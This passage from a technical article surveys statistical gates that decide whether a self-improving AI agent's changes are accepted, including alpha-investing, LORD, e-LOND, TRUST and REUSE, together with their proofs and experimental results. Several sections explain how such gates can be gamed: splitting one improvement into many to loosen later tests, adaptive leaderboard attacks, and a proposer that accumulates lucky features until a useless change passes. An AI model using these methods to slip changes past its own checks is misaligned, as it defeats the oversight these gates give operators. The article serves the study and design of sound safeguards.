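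In their analysis, the acceptance rule itself limits how far the agent can improve. The rule requires a minimum gain on tasks the agent used to fail and limits the average change on tasks it used to solve. Since that change could be a loss, the gain must outweigh the full change permitted. Suppose the permitted average change is 5 percentage points. An agent that fails 30 per cent of tasks could lose up to 3.5 points overall on the other 70 per cent, so its overall gain from the failed tasks must exceed 3.5 points. Once the agent fails only 4 per cent, it can gain at most 4 points but could lose 4.8, so the rule rejects even a perfect candidate. With pass-or-fail scoring and no measurement error, progress would end at a success rate of about 95 per cent.

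An alternative rule from the same paper measures how much each candidate actually loses on previously solved tasks. It can approve improvements above that ceiling, but it still needs more evaluation as the agent approaches a perfect score. For any rule that keeps errors rare, halving the gap to a perfect score at least doubles the number of candidate runs needed in the worst case. Under the evaluation plan that Cai and colleagues analyse, each part of the evaluation roughly quadruples when the gap halves.

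An operator can retest rejected candidates to find out whether the proposals or the evidence is limiting improvement. Cai and colleagues did this with 288 attempted changes to an agent that solves data-science programming problems. On separate audit tasks, between 26 and 39 per cent of the attempts met the target, depending on how the agent generated them, but the gate had approved only two of the 288. During validation, one rejected change appeared to add 14.6 points on previously failed tasks. The gate rejected it because the lower confidence limit was 3.8 points and the gate required 5. Further runs supported a true overall gain of at least 5.6 points on the audit tasks.

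Lack of evidence therefore stopped at least one good change. The other figures are harder to interpret because each percentage is based on 56 audit tasks per setting and has a wide uncertainty range, the narrowest running from 12.5 to 56.3 per cent. The target also permitted an average change of 50 points on previously solved tasks, so a candidate could meet it and still be worse overall. Hu and Tang found that only 4 to 39 per cent of later rewrites helped, which is more direct evidence of how scarce good proposals can be.

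### Losing the ability to learn

The remaining ceiling concerns the range of programs an agent can turn itself into. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) measures that range by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the available predictors can label in every possible way. If the range is too flexible for the data, some predictor will fit almost any set of results, including pure noise, so a good fit is weak evidence of how well the predictor will perform on new examples.

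Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that separates two classes of points on a line using a polynomial. A higher degree never makes the best fit to the existing data worse, so an agent rewarded for fit can keep raising it. Each step looks reasonable, but the VC dimension grows without limit. They prove that an agent keeps a guarantee of learning from a finite sample, whatever the distribution of the data, if and only if the VC dimension of everything it might become stays bounded. This is a worst-case result, so an agent that breaks the condition may still learn well on the tasks it meets.

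The proposed gate combines a cap on this capacity with a required improvement on validation data. Because the error bound covers every predictor under the cap at once, the chance of a false acceptance does not grow with the number of tests, and the gate never has to become stricter. However, it is demanding from the start. With a cap of 100 and 10,000 validation examples, and ignoring constant factors, a candidate would have to beat the incumbent by more than 20 percentage points on those examples.

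The guarantee requires that the agent cannot weaken its own gate, and Wang and colleagues do not claim to have solved the problem of protecting it. If the gate holds, every accepted change reduces the true error by at least a fixed amount, so the number of accepted changes is limited. If an agent starts with an error rate of 40 per cent and the best possible rate under the cap is 10 per cent, it can make at most 30 changes that each reduce the error by one percentage point or more. Once no improvement of the required size is left under the cap, the gate accepts no further changes.

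## Can confirmed improvements earn back the error budget?

Under an alpha-spending schedule, the error budget only shrinks, however many real improvements the gate accepts. This is unavoidable if the operator wants to limit the chance of any false acceptance in the chain, because accepting a real improvement does not make a false acceptance elsewhere less likely. If the operator instead limits the share of acceptances that are false, each real improvement allows for more errors, since one false acceptance among 100 is a smaller share than one among 10. Alpha-investing uses this allowance to raise the significance level of later tests.

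### Foster and Stine's rule

*Cost-aware Generalized α-investing for Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022) traces the idea of error probability as a form of wealth to Tukey, who proposed it in 1991 for controlling the familywise error rate. Foster and Stine (2008), in *Alpha-Investing*, added a way to earn more of it. The operator chooses a limit q for the error rate and a constant η, which is 1 in the example below. The gate then works as follows:

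1. It starts with a wealth of q × η.
2. Before each test it chooses a level a, for which the price is a/(1 − a). The price may not exceed the current wealth.
3. If the candidate fails, the gate pays the price.
4. If the candidate passes, the gate pays nothing and earns a reward of at most q.

The operator can choose almost any rule for setting the levels. In this invented run, q is 0.05 and the gate always risks half its wealth.

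| Test | Wealth before | Level | Decision | Change | Wealth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0500 | 0.0244 | Reject | −0.0250 | 0.0250 |
| 2 | 0.0250 | 0.0123 | Reject | −0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| 3 | 0.0125 | 0.0062 | Accept | +0.0500 | 0.0625 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.0303 | Reject | −0.0313 | 0.0313 |
| 5 | 0.0313 | 0.0154 | Accept | +0.0500 | 0.0813 |
| 6 | 0.0813 | 0.0390 | Accept | +0.0500 | 0.1313 |
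| 7 | 0.1313 | 0.0616 | Reject | −0.0656 | 0.0656 |
| 8 | 0.0656 | 0.0318 | Reject | −0.0328 | 0.0328 |

The eighth test has a level of 0.032. Under the schedule δ/[k(k + 1)] with a budget of 0.05, its level would have been 0.0007 regardless of the earlier results. But if the gate had rejected all eight candidates, its wealth would have fallen to 0.0002, so alpha-investing protects against alpha-death only while candidates keep passing.

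The price is a/(1 − a) because a useless candidate fails with probability at least 1 − a. The gate therefore pays at least a on average for testing it, which covers the chance of accepting it by mistake. Over a whole run, the payments are on average at least as large as the number of false acceptances. They cannot exceed the starting wealth plus the rewards, so

average false acceptances ≤ q × (average acceptances + η).

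The marginal false discovery rate, or mFDR, is the average number of false acceptances divided by the bracket on the right. Alpha-investing keeps it at or below q. If no candidate is better than the incumbent, every acceptance is false, and the inequality limits the average number of acceptances to about 0.053 in the example.

The mFDR is a ratio of two averages, so it can be low even when many runs are bad. Suppose half of all runs accept one change, which is false, and the other half accept 99 changes, all real improvements. Runs then average 0.5 false acceptances out of 50 acceptances, which gives an mFDR of 1 per cent. The ordinary false discovery rate is 50 per cent, because in half of the runs every acceptance is false. Javanmard and Montanari pointed out in 2015 that alpha-investing is not guaranteed in general to control the ordinary rate.

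### How later methods set their levels

Foster and Stine's rule ties together a test's level, the amount deducted from the error budget, and the reward for passing. *Generalized Alpha Investing* (Aharoni and Rosset, 2013) separates them. Under its rule, the gate deducts φ for every test, whether or not the candidate passes. For a test at level a, the reward can be at most the smaller of φ + b and φ/a + b − 1, where b is a constant. With φ = 0.01 and b = 0.045, a level of 0.0099 allows a reward of 0.055, a level of 0.01 allows 0.045, and a level of 0.01047 allows almost nothing. The operator can thus give up some future error budget for a slightly better chance of accepting the present candidate.

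Javanmard and Montanari (2017), in *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance*, proved that such rules also control the ordinary false discovery rate under three conditions. The starting wealth and b must add up to at most q, an extra earlier acceptance must never lower the level of a later test, and the tests must be independent.

LOND, short for "levels based on number of discoveries", is the simplest of the later methods. The operator divides q into shares β₁, β₂, β₃ and so on, as in alpha-spending, and test k has the level

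βₖ × (acceptances so far + 1).

If the shares are 0.05/[k(k + 1)] and the gate has accepted 20 candidates in 100 tests, test 101 has a level of about 0.0001 instead of 0.000005. The multiplication is safe because a false acceptance that follows 20 other acceptances is one of at least 21, so it adds at most 1/21 to the final false share. It can therefore be 21 times as likely and still add no more than βₖ on average. These average contributions add up to at most q.

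LORD ("levels based on recent discovery") restarts its schedule of test levels at each acceptance. In the first of its three versions, a test's level depends only on m, the number of tests since the last acceptance. If the schedule is 0.045/[m(m + 1)], the tenth test after an acceptance has a level of 0.0004, whether it is the 100th test overall or the 10,000th. The second version adds up the schedules that all past acceptances started. The third spreads the wealth held at the last acceptance over the tests that follow. Javanmard and Montanari support the third version's error control with simulations rather than a proof.

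*Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020) presents LORD's ability to earn wealth as its main difference from alpha-spending. In this account, the gate invests its wealth in levels to make as many acceptances as possible. Javanmard and Montanari prove that LORD avoids alpha-death if good candidates keep arriving at random at a constant rate, the tests are independent and the schedule falls slowly enough. Under these conditions, the proportion of real improvements that LORD accepts does not converge to zero. If an agent were running out of improvements, the gaps between acceptances would grow and the levels would shrink again.

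They also compared the methods in simulated series of 3,000 tests, with a limit of 5 per cent on the false discovery rate. All of them kept the rate below the limit, and alpha-spending was far stricter than necessary. LORD did especially well when real effects were rare. When the tests most likely to succeed came first, these methods could find more real effects than a standard method applied after all the results are in.

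SAFFRON (2018) and ADDIS (2019) conserve the error budget by deducting from it for only some tests. Both use the test's p-value, which is the probability of seeing evidence at least as favourable as that observed if the candidate were no better than the incumbent. SAFFRON deducts nothing when the p-value is below a cut-off fixed in advance, and deducts more than the test's level otherwise. For example, with a cut-off of 0.5 it deducts twice the level. If the level is 0.01, a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent uses none of the budget half of the time and 0.02 the other half, so the average is still 0.01. A good candidate usually has a small p-value, so it uses none of the budget even if it narrowly fails.

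A candidate much worse than the incumbent has a p-value near 1, so SAFFRON almost always deducts twice the test level from the error budget. ADDIS avoids this by ignoring large p-values as well. With cut-offs of 0.25 and 0.5, it deducts four times the level when the p-value falls between them and nothing otherwise. The average deduction is again 0.01 for a candidate as good as the incumbent, but almost zero for a clearly worse one. This should suit self-improving agents, which propose many obviously harmful changes. ADDIS also requires that the small p-values of useless candidates remain valid after rescaling, a condition that common one-sided tests satisfy.

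All these methods budget only for error probability, although a stricter significance level also requires more test tasks. *Cost-aware Generalized α-investing for Multiple Hypothesis Testing* also budgets for data collection, and chooses the level and the number of observations together.

### Early successes can pay for later carelessness

Suppose a gate uses Foster and Stine's rule with q at 0.05, and the first 100 candidates are obvious improvements that all pass. The gate's wealth is then 5.05. If the agent runs out of good ideas, the gate has enough wealth to test useless candidates at a level of 0.5, where each candidate that fails reduces its wealth by 1. On average it will accept about five of them before its wealth falls below 1. About 5 per cent of all acceptances are then false, so the rule's guarantee still holds, but half of the gate's recent decisions were wrong.

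This is a natural danger in self-improvement, since the easy gains are likely to come first. An agent could also cause it by splitting one large improvement into ten small ones. If all ten pass, LOND multiplies the next level by 11 instead of 2, although the agent is no better than it would have been after the single large change.

Under a remedy from 2017, every acceptance, true or false, counts fully when it happens and a little less after each later test. With a discount factor of 0.99, an acceptance counts 0.37 after 100 more tests and 0.007 after 500. Ninety improvements from more than 500 tests ago would together count for less than one new acceptance. If ten false acceptances in a row followed, the discounted false share would be over 90 per cent, while the ordinary share would be 10 per cent. To keep the discounted share low, the gate's old wealth has to decay too, so that it cannot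 build up and allow a period of loose testing later.

The disadvantage is that a gate with no recent acceptances has little error budget left. The discounted share is also a strange measure for permanent changes, because old false acceptances count for less and less even though the changes remain in the agent's code.

### When one decision shapes the next candidate

The proofs for LORD, SAFFRON and ADDIS assume independent tests. Javanmard and Montanari give two reasons why this assumption may fail. Tests may reuse the same data, and the choice of a new hypothesis may depend on past outcomes. The second always applies to a self-improving agent, because it writes each candidate by editing whichever version survived. Fresh tasks keep each test valid, but they do not make the results independent.

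For example, take the first version of LORD with a limit of 5 per cent, a starting wealth of 0.005 and a reward of 0.045. The first candidate is an obvious improvement, and more arrive from time to time. Between them, the gate tests enough useless candidates to use up nearly all of each reward, so each stretch has about a 4.5 per cent chance of producing a false acceptance. Suppose the first false acceptance damages the agent so badly that it never proposes another real improvement. If this happens after one improvement, half of the acceptances are false; after two, a third; and after three, a quarter.

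The false share averages more than 10 per cent across all possible runs, twice the limit. Each test was valid, but the false acceptances prevented later improvements that would have lowered this share. The mFDR remains below 5 per cent because runs average about 22 improvements and slightly more than one false acceptance.

Javanmard and Montanari's fix modifies LORD so that the levels shrink with the total number of tests instead of the number since the last acceptance. The schedule must also be stricter by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the test number and is about 8 at test 1,000. With both changes, LORD keeps the false discovery rate within the limit under any dependence between valid p-values. However, much of the original problem returns because an acceptance still adds wealth but no longer restarts the schedule.

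The table compares the guarantees. FDR stands for the ordinary false discovery rate, and the middle column describes a chain that tests every candidate on fresh tasks.

| Method | Independent tests | Candidates depend on earlier results | Any dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-investing | mFDR; FDR under the three conditions above | mFDR | No simple limit |
| LOND | FDR | FDR | FDR with stricter levels |
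| LORD, versions 1 and 2 | FDR | mFDR | FDR with stricter levels |
| SAFFRON and ADDIS | FDR | mFDR | No general guarantee |

LOND does better in the middle column because its argument depends only on the number of acceptances made before the test. The candidate's own result cannot affect that number, although it may affect everything afterwards.

### How e-values avoid the assumption

An e-value is the wealth that an e-process has reached when the test stops. For a useless candidate its average is at most 1. e-LOND uses LOND's levels and accepts a candidate when its e-value reaches 1 divided by the level. The proof takes four steps:

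1. If the gate accepts a candidate, the level times the e-value is at least 1. The chance of a false acceptance is therefore no more than the average of that product.
2. A false acceptance after R others adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the final false share.
3. The level is βₖ × (R + 1). Multiplying the bounds from the first two steps cancels R + 1 and leaves βₖ times the e-value.
4. This averages at most βₖ, and the shares βₖ add up to at most q.

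Because R no longer appears, it does not matter how the number of earlier acceptances is related to the present evidence. With p-values, a candidate might pass by luck in exactly the runs where R is large and the level is lenient, so LOND needs stricter levels under arbitrary dependence.

e-LORD is more flexible, since it spends a fraction of whatever budget remains and can choose that fraction from earlier results. βₖ then varies from run to run, and step 4 works only if the e-value of a useless candidate averages at most 1 given everything that happened before. Fresh tasks satisfy this condition. Reused tasks may violate it, and they may also violate the weaker condition of e-LOND. If an agent wrote a candidate to suit particular tasks, its e-value on those tasks can average more than 1, so it is not a valid e-value at all.

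### How TRUST sets its levels

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) applies e-LORD to agents that edit their own harness. Its gate, TRUST, limits the "false evolution rate", which is the expected share of accepted updates that lower the true score by a set tolerance ε or more. With a tolerance of ten percentage points, an update that lowers the true score by nine points does not count as false, so the false evolution rate is a weaker measure than the false discovery rate.

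For a planned run of T rounds and a budget q, the rule is:

1. Take a share of the remaining budget. By default this is an equal share for each remaining round.
2. Multiply it by the number of acceptances so far plus one. The result, up to a fixed maximum, is the level.
3. Subtract the level divided by that same number from the budget, whatever the test decides.

With a budget of 0.1 over 100 rounds, each equal share is 0.001. The first test has a level of 0.001, so the e-value must reach 1,000. After 20 acceptances the level is 0.021 and an e-value of 48 is enough, though each test still uses 0.001 of the budget. Under the bet that PACE uses, the number of consecutive wins needed would fall from 18 to 10.

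The higher level makes a false acceptance more likely. Suppose that in this run every fifth candidate is a clear improvement and passes, while the other 80 are useless and each passes independently with probability equal to its test's level. The chance of at least one false acceptance is then about 57 per cent, compared with under 8 per cent if every test had kept the level of 0.001.

A language model can move budget between rounds. Before each test, it reads the proposed change and the feedback from earlier rounds, then assesses factors such as safety and how well the change is likely to generalise. The gate uses this assessment to scale the round's equal share of the budget, within fixed limits. A poor assessment can waste budget on a weak candidate or leave too little for a good one, but it cannot break the guarantee, because the gate sets the level before the test results are available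 and never uses more than the remaining budget.

TRUST also tries to correct for reused tasks. It draws a sample from a fixed pool of validation tasks in each round, so later samples contain tasks whose results may have influenced the proposals. The gate multiplies the probability that its next task has already been used by a constant, β, and requires a correspondingly better score. The experiments used β = 0.01, which is two percentage points of score difference on Gao and colleagues' scale. When every task in the pool has been used, the gate tests whether the candidate loses less than eight points, instead of less than ten.

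The guarantee holds only if reusing tasks raises an unacceptable candidate's score by no more than this allowance. Gao and colleagues do not say how to estimate the right value from data, and an operator could check it only with fresh tasks, which the gate lacks. The allowance mattered in the experiments because tasks were drawn repeatedly from the same pool of 200. At 40 tasks per round, about 89 per cent of the pool would on average have been used by the eleventh of 30 rounds. In a separate stress test, a greedy agent wrote and judged its changes on the same 20 examples. By round 10, its score on them had risen by 24.4 points, while its score on other examples had fallen by 2.2. The gap grew by an average of nearly three points per round, which is more than the allowance, although the reuse was much heavier than in TRUST.

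### What the TRUST experiments found

Gao and colleagues tested TRUST with two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. On three benchmarks, the agents answered questions that require information from several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA), answered questions about a given text (DROP) or wrote programs (APPS). Each agent's harness began with deliberate weaknesses, such as an instruction to answer every question with the first title shown. This gave the agents obvious improvements to find early and a level of performance to protect later.

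TRUST had a budget of 0.30 and a tolerance of ten points. The other gates were greedy acceptance, PACE at a level of 0.05, and two versions of Wu and colleagues' gate with an error budget for the whole chain. Every combination of gate, model and benchmark had five runs of 30 rounds, and the true effects were measured on 300 separate examples. The table averages the six combinations of model and benchmark. It counts an accepted change as false if it did not improve the measured score, which is a stricter standard than TRUST's own guarantee. The last column gives the largest fall from any score to a later one.

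| Gate | Gain, points | Acceptances that were false | Improving candidates accepted | Largest fall, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.59% | 50.6% | 4.96 |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8.4% | 0.01 |
| Chain budget, Hoeffding bound | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% | 0 |
| Chain budget, Bernstein bound | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.84 | 2.78% | 14.3% | 0.05 |

TRUST made far fewer false acceptances than the greedy gate and avoided the greedy gate's losses. All of TRUST's false acceptances occurred in two of its 30 runs. TRUST's advantage in final score is less certain. The greedy gate ended higher than TRUST in two of the six combinations, by nearly five points in one. TRUST beat PACE in all six, but by only 2.4 points on average, and PACE had the lower false share.

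The comparison with the chain budgets is one-sided because each candidate was tested on at most 40 tasks. Even with a very lax budget of 0.5, the Hoeffding version required an apparent gain of more than 32 points in the first round and larger gains in later rounds. In Sun and colleagues' experiment with 10,000 examples, dividing the level over the run lowered the result by only a third of a point, which suggests that much of this gap comes from the shortage of data.

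Earned budget also seems unlikely to explain TRUST's results. With equal shares, TRUST's first level was 0.01, and it would have needed four acceptances to reach the 0.05 that PACE used throughout, yet it accepted more improvements than PACE. The tolerance is a more likely cause. When Gao and colleagues set the tolerance to zero for HotpotQA with DeepSeek, TRUST accepted nothing in any run.

| Tolerance, points | Gain, points | Acceptances that were false | Largest fall, points |
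|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 0% | 0 |
| 10 | 11.6 | 10% | 0.02 |
| 15 | 11.6 | 58% | 5.33 |

A tolerance of 15 points made TRUST about as error-prone as the greedy gate, so its good results depend on a suitable tolerance. They may also depend on the small samples, because TRUST tests only whether a candidate loses less than ten points. With enough fresh tasks, it would accept nearly every change that has no effect.

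The two parts of the gate can reinforce each other. On 40 fresh tasks, a candidate with exactly the same results as the incumbent reaches an e-value of about 9.5, because each tie is evidence against a ten-point loss. With equal shares of the budget, this e-value would be enough to pass after ten acceptances, unless the maximum level prevented it. Slightly worse candidates can pass in the same way, and their losses can add up over a long chain.

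Gao and colleagues did not test TRUST without the multiplication by past acceptances, so they did not directly measure the value of earning budget. When they replaced the language model's multipliers with equal shares, the final score on HotpotQA with DeepSeek fell from 44.9 to 43.8 per cent, but the standard errors were 1.4 and 1.2 points, so chance could easily explain the difference.

### What a limit on the false share allows

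At a limit of 10 per cent, a chain with 1,000 acceptances may contain about 100 false ones. Under TRUST's definition and experimental settings, 300 of the 1,000 could each lower the agent's score by ten points or more without breaking the guarantee. The actual rates in the experiments were much lower, but the experiments ran for only 30 rounds.

The limit also applies to an average over possible runs. If one run in ten accepted only false changes and the other nine made no errors, the false discovery rate would still be 10 per cent. Javanmard and Montanari therefore also developed rules that limit the probability that a large share of the changes accepted in a single run are false. An operator with only one agent may care more about that probability than about the average.

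Neither kind of limit depends on how much damage a false acceptance does. If the only false acceptance among 1,000 destroys the agent's ability to test itself, the false share is just 0.1 per cent. The gate may also be at its most lenient by then. With a budget of 0.1 over 10,000 rounds, TRUST's level rises from 0.00001 at the first test to 0.01 after 999 acceptances. A destructive change proposed then would face this easier test unless the language model identified the danger and lowered the level.

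## What if every change is judged on the same benchmark?

Most of the guarantees so far require fresh tasks for each candidate. Test tasks are expensive, though, and self-improving agents usually run every candidate on the same benchmark. Earlier results then shape later candidates, which may fit chance features of those particular tasks and push the rate of false acceptances far above the test's level. Adaptive data analysis is the study of this problem.

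Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that requires no skill at all. A competition has a secret answer sheet for yes-or-no questions and reports the score of every entry. A contestant does the following:

1. Submit many sheets of random answers.
2. Keep the sheets that score at least half.
3. Answer each question by majority vote among the kept sheets.

Each kept sheet matches the secret answers slightly better than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 questions and 1,000 random sheets, the final sheet would score about 61 per cent, but only 50 per cent on new questions. If the contestant had written all the sheets in advance, the best of them would score only about 53 per cent. Correcting for the number of tests allows for a chance gain of that size, but not for the larger gain that comes from using the scores to write the next entry.

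Routine analysis can have the same effect. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 20,000 examples with random labels and 10,000 variables of noise. They used half of the examples for training and set the other half aside for checking, as a holdout set. They kept variables whose correlation with the labels had the same sign in both halves, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy appeared to be 63 per cent on the holdout set, but its true accuracy was 50 per cent.

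### Older remedies that limit what a benchmark reveals

Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout, called Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout set. For each question, the program compares the result on the training data with the result on the holdout data. If they are close, it returns the training result, so the analyst learns only that the two agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout result with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. Noise in both the comparison and the answer limits how much any single holdout example can affect what the analyst sees.

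The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. The number that do is limited to roughly the square of the number of holdout examples. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) later tried to avoid this limit. Answering every question in full takes much more data. According to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), the amount that computationally efficient methods need grows with about the square root of the number of questions.

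The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's remedy for competitions, releases a new score only when an entry beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. With a margin of one percentage point, it can release only about 100 new scores, however many entries the contestant submits. Blum and Hardt count all the possible sequences of releases and apply the union bound to them. For k entries and n questions, the error in the reported best score is then at most about the cube root of log(k)/n, ignoring constants. With an ordinary leaderboard, the attack described above produces an error of about √(k/n), which grows much faster with k.

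On 1,785 real entries to a photo-rating contest, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard of Kaggle, the company that ran the contest. There had been little overfitting to correct. Blum and Hardt suggest that reusing a benchmark sometimes does less harm than theory allows because contestants who only check whether an entry clearly beats their previous best are in effect already using the Ladder.

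Dwork and colleagues also proposed a method called SparseValidate, which is closer to a gate for self-modification. It returns only yes or no and stops after a fixed number of yeses, B. A series of m questions can produce at most mᴮ patterns of answers, so a mistaken yes is at most mᴮ times as likely as it would be on fresh data.

### How REUSE decides

Sun and colleagues turned this counting argument into an error budget for a whole chain. Their gate, REUSE, which they published in September 2026, uses one fixed set of evaluation tasks. In each round:

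1. The proposer writes K candidates, using separate development data and the gate's earlier decisions.
2. The gate runs the incumbent and the candidates on the evaluation tasks. For each candidate, it applies an exact paired test to the tasks on which only one version succeeds.
3. If several candidates pass, the gate accepts the one with the largest average gain.
4. The proposer learns which candidate the gate accepted, if any, but sees no scores.

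The guarantee holds only if the evaluation tasks are a random sample that had no influence on the proposer, the development data or the starting agent. A public benchmark that the language model saw in training would not qualify. After that, information about the tasks may also reach the proposer only through the gate's decisions. An operator who looked at the scores and then rewrote the proposer's instructions would break this condition.

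Even a series of bare accept-or-reject decisions reveals something about the tasks. REUSE deals with this by considering every series of decisions that could have occurred. Suppose the proposer writes one candidate per round. Before the third round, there are four possible histories: two rejections, two acceptances, or one of each in either order. Each history leads to a particular incumbent and third candidate. Someone who knew the proposer's program, its random choices and its development data could write out all four possible third candidates before anyone looked at the evaluation tasks.

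An ordinary test is valid for each of those four candidates. The agent will meet only one of them, but the evaluation tasks influence which one. If the gate accounts for the chance of an error on any of the four, it is safe whichever one appears. TRUST instead corrects for reuse with an allowance, and the operator has to guess how large it should be.

### The level and the proof

Suppose that the gate has accepted p candidates before round t. There are C(t − 1, p) ways to choose the rounds in which those acceptances occurred, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In each of those rounds, the gate could have accepted any of K candidates. This gives C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ histories. Each history leads to K new candidates, so the level for each candidate is

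δ(t, p) = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹].

Here α is the error budget for the whole chain. The proof has four steps:

1. Fix the proposer's random choices, the development data and the starting agent. The evaluation tasks are still a random sample, because none of these things depends on them.
2. Each possible history now determines the incumbent and the next K candidates. Any of these candidates that is useless passes with probability at most δ(t, p).
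3. Add up these probabilities for every history with p acceptances before round t. The number of comparisons cancels the last two factors in the formula, leaving α / [t(t + 1)(p + 1)(p + 2)].
4. Add over all values of t and p. The series 1/[t(t + 1)] sums to 1, and so does 1/[(p + 1)(p + 2)], so the total is at most α.

By the union bound, the chance that a useless candidate passes in at least one of these histories is at most α. The real run follows one of them, so its chance of containing a false acceptance is also at most α. The argument holds for a chain of any length and for any proposer that meets the two conditions.

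### What counting the histories costs

At round 200, after 10 acceptances and with 8 candidates per round, there are about 2.3 × 10²⁵ possible histories. With α at 0.05, the level δ for each candidate is about 5 × 10⁻³⁵. The test uses half of δ and a lower bound on the improvement uses the other half, so the test's strictness depends on ln(2/δ), which is about 80.

Sun and colleagues give an approximate formula for the smallest improvement that the gate can reliably detect:

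√(2d × ln(2/δ) / n),

where n is the number of evaluation tasks and d is the share on which the two versions get different results. The table assumes 10,000 tasks, 5 per cent disagreement and round 200. Its first two rows show budgets that ignore the histories.

| Budget | Level per candidate | ln(2/δ) | Smallest detectable gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 divided equally among 1,600 tests | 0.000031 | 11 | 1.1 |
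| 0.05/[t(t + 1)], shared by 8 candidates | 0.00000016 | 16 | 1.3 |
| REUSE, no earlier acceptances | 0.000000078 | 17 | 1.3 |
| REUSE, 3 earlier acceptances | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 40 | 2.0 |
| REUSE, 10 earlier acceptances | 5.1 × 10⁻³⁵ | 80 | 2.8 |

Rejections raise the smallest detectable gain only slightly, because a long run of them is a single history, but acceptances raise it much more. After ten acceptances, it is a little over twice what it would be under the shrinking budget that ignores histories. A candidate would have to win about 390 of the 500 tasks on which the two versions differ, compared with about 310 under that budget.

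With only 2,000 tasks, the versions would differ on about 100. A candidate that won all 100 would still be rejected, because the test requires at least 115 wins even with no losses. A long chain on a small benchmark could therefore stop accepting any candidates, even very good ones.

### Is some of this strictness unavoidable?

Sun and colleagues show that it is for a class of threshold rules. These rules divide a candidate's average lead by a measure of its noise and accept the best candidate if the result exceeds a threshold. The threshold may depend on the round and on the number of earlier acceptances. The proof constructs a proposer that sees only the decisions and still tricks the gate:

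1. The proposer gives each candidate a small real improvement and a new feature that helps on some tasks, hurts on others and has no effect on average.
2. It chooses the size of the improvement so that the candidate passes only if the useless feature happens to do well on the evaluation tasks. Each acceptance is correct, but it reveals a lucky feature.
3. After P acceptances, the proposer submits a candidate that adds a second dose of all P lucky features and no real improvement.

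The lucky leads of P features add up in proportion to P, while the noise grows only with √P. If each feature is ahead by two standard errors, 25 of them together are ahead by ten standard errors. This is the majority-vote attack again, carried out through accept-or-reject decisions.

To resist it, half the square of the threshold must grow roughly as P × ln(Kt/P). If the threshold stays below this rate by a fixed factor, the chance of a false acceptance approaches 1 as P grows, provided there are enough evaluation tasks. REUSE's ln(2/δ) grows at the same leading rate, but a budget that depends only on the number of tests grows too slowly.

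The construction uses scores that can take many values between 0 and 1, and Sun and colleagues note that it does not establish the same limit for all gates that mark tasks pass or fail. The result also excludes gates that add random noise to their thresholds, as Thresholdout does. The proof assumes a proposer designed to exploit known thresholds, whereas an ordinary language model searching for improvements may adapt much less to the evaluation tasks.

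### The experiment on forest data

The forest-classification experiment described earlier, which used the Covertype data set, also included REUSE and four other gates, again with 30 runs at each evaluation-set size. The proposer, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could change at most two of the program's settings at a time. It received scores on the evaluation set under the other gates but only decisions under REUSE.

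Five gates accepted the candidate with the largest positive gain but differed in which versions the proposer edited or saw. Under the simplest gate, the proposer always edited the incumbent. The SICA-style gate also showed it the highest-scoring earlier versions, and the DGM-style gate chose a version to edit from an archive, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. "Elite" picked one of the four best versions, and "niche-elite" picked the best version from a randomly chosen group of similar ones.

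The table gives acceptances per run, the share of all acceptances that were false, and the average final gain in percentage points. The row for level 0.05 stands in for PACE.

| Gate | Accepted, 2,000 examples | False | Gain | Accepted, 10,000 examples | False | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, best candidate | 13.0 | 19% | 7.04 | 14.2 | 17% | 7.19 |
| SICA-style | 12.3 | 19% | 6.36 | 12.5 | 16% | 6.56 |
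| DGM-style | 6.4 | 18% | 3.89 | 7.2 | 8% | 4.03 |
| Elite | 14.3 | 21% | 6.72 | 13.7 | 14% | 6.85 |
| Niche-elite | 12.3 | 19% | 6.46 | 12.4 | 12% | 6.37 |
| Level 0.05 per candidate | 6.4 | 2% | 6.45 | 8.1 | 1% | 7.23 |
| Level divided equally | 1.3 | 0% | 2.35 | 6.5 | 0% | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0% | 7.02 | 5.9 | 0% | 7.19 |

None of REUSE's 274 acceptances was false, and it finished about level with the best of the other gates. With no errors in 30 runs, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent per run, so the experiment cannot confirm the 5 per cent limit, which comes from the proof.

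The result also doesn't show that counting histories prevented any errors. The gate that divided the level equally ignored the histories and let the proposer see the scores, but it also made no false acceptances in 232. Reuse generally did little harm. Under the simplest greedy gate, the evaluation set overstated the final gain by 0.43 points with 2,000 examples and by 0.15 with 10,000, and some of that overstatement came from picking the best of eight candidates.

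REUSE's large advantage over equal division with 2,000 examples probably comes from how rarely it used the evaluation set. It first screened candidates on 20,000 development examples and submitted a candidate only if it was significantly better there. In ten further runs, it used the evaluation set an average of 4.3 times in 200 rounds. The formula counts only those uses and, with one candidate at a time, sets K to 1. After half was set aside for the lower bound, the first test had a level of 0.006, compared with 0.00003 under equal division. Even the fourth test, after three acceptances, had a level of 0.00006. The other gates had no such screening, so the comparison combines the effect of the gate with that of the extra development data.

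Sun and colleagues also tried a version that used the evaluation set in every round, testing the candidate that did best on the development data. It again made no false acceptances, but it accepted only 1.0 change per run with 2,000 examples and 3.3 with 10,000.

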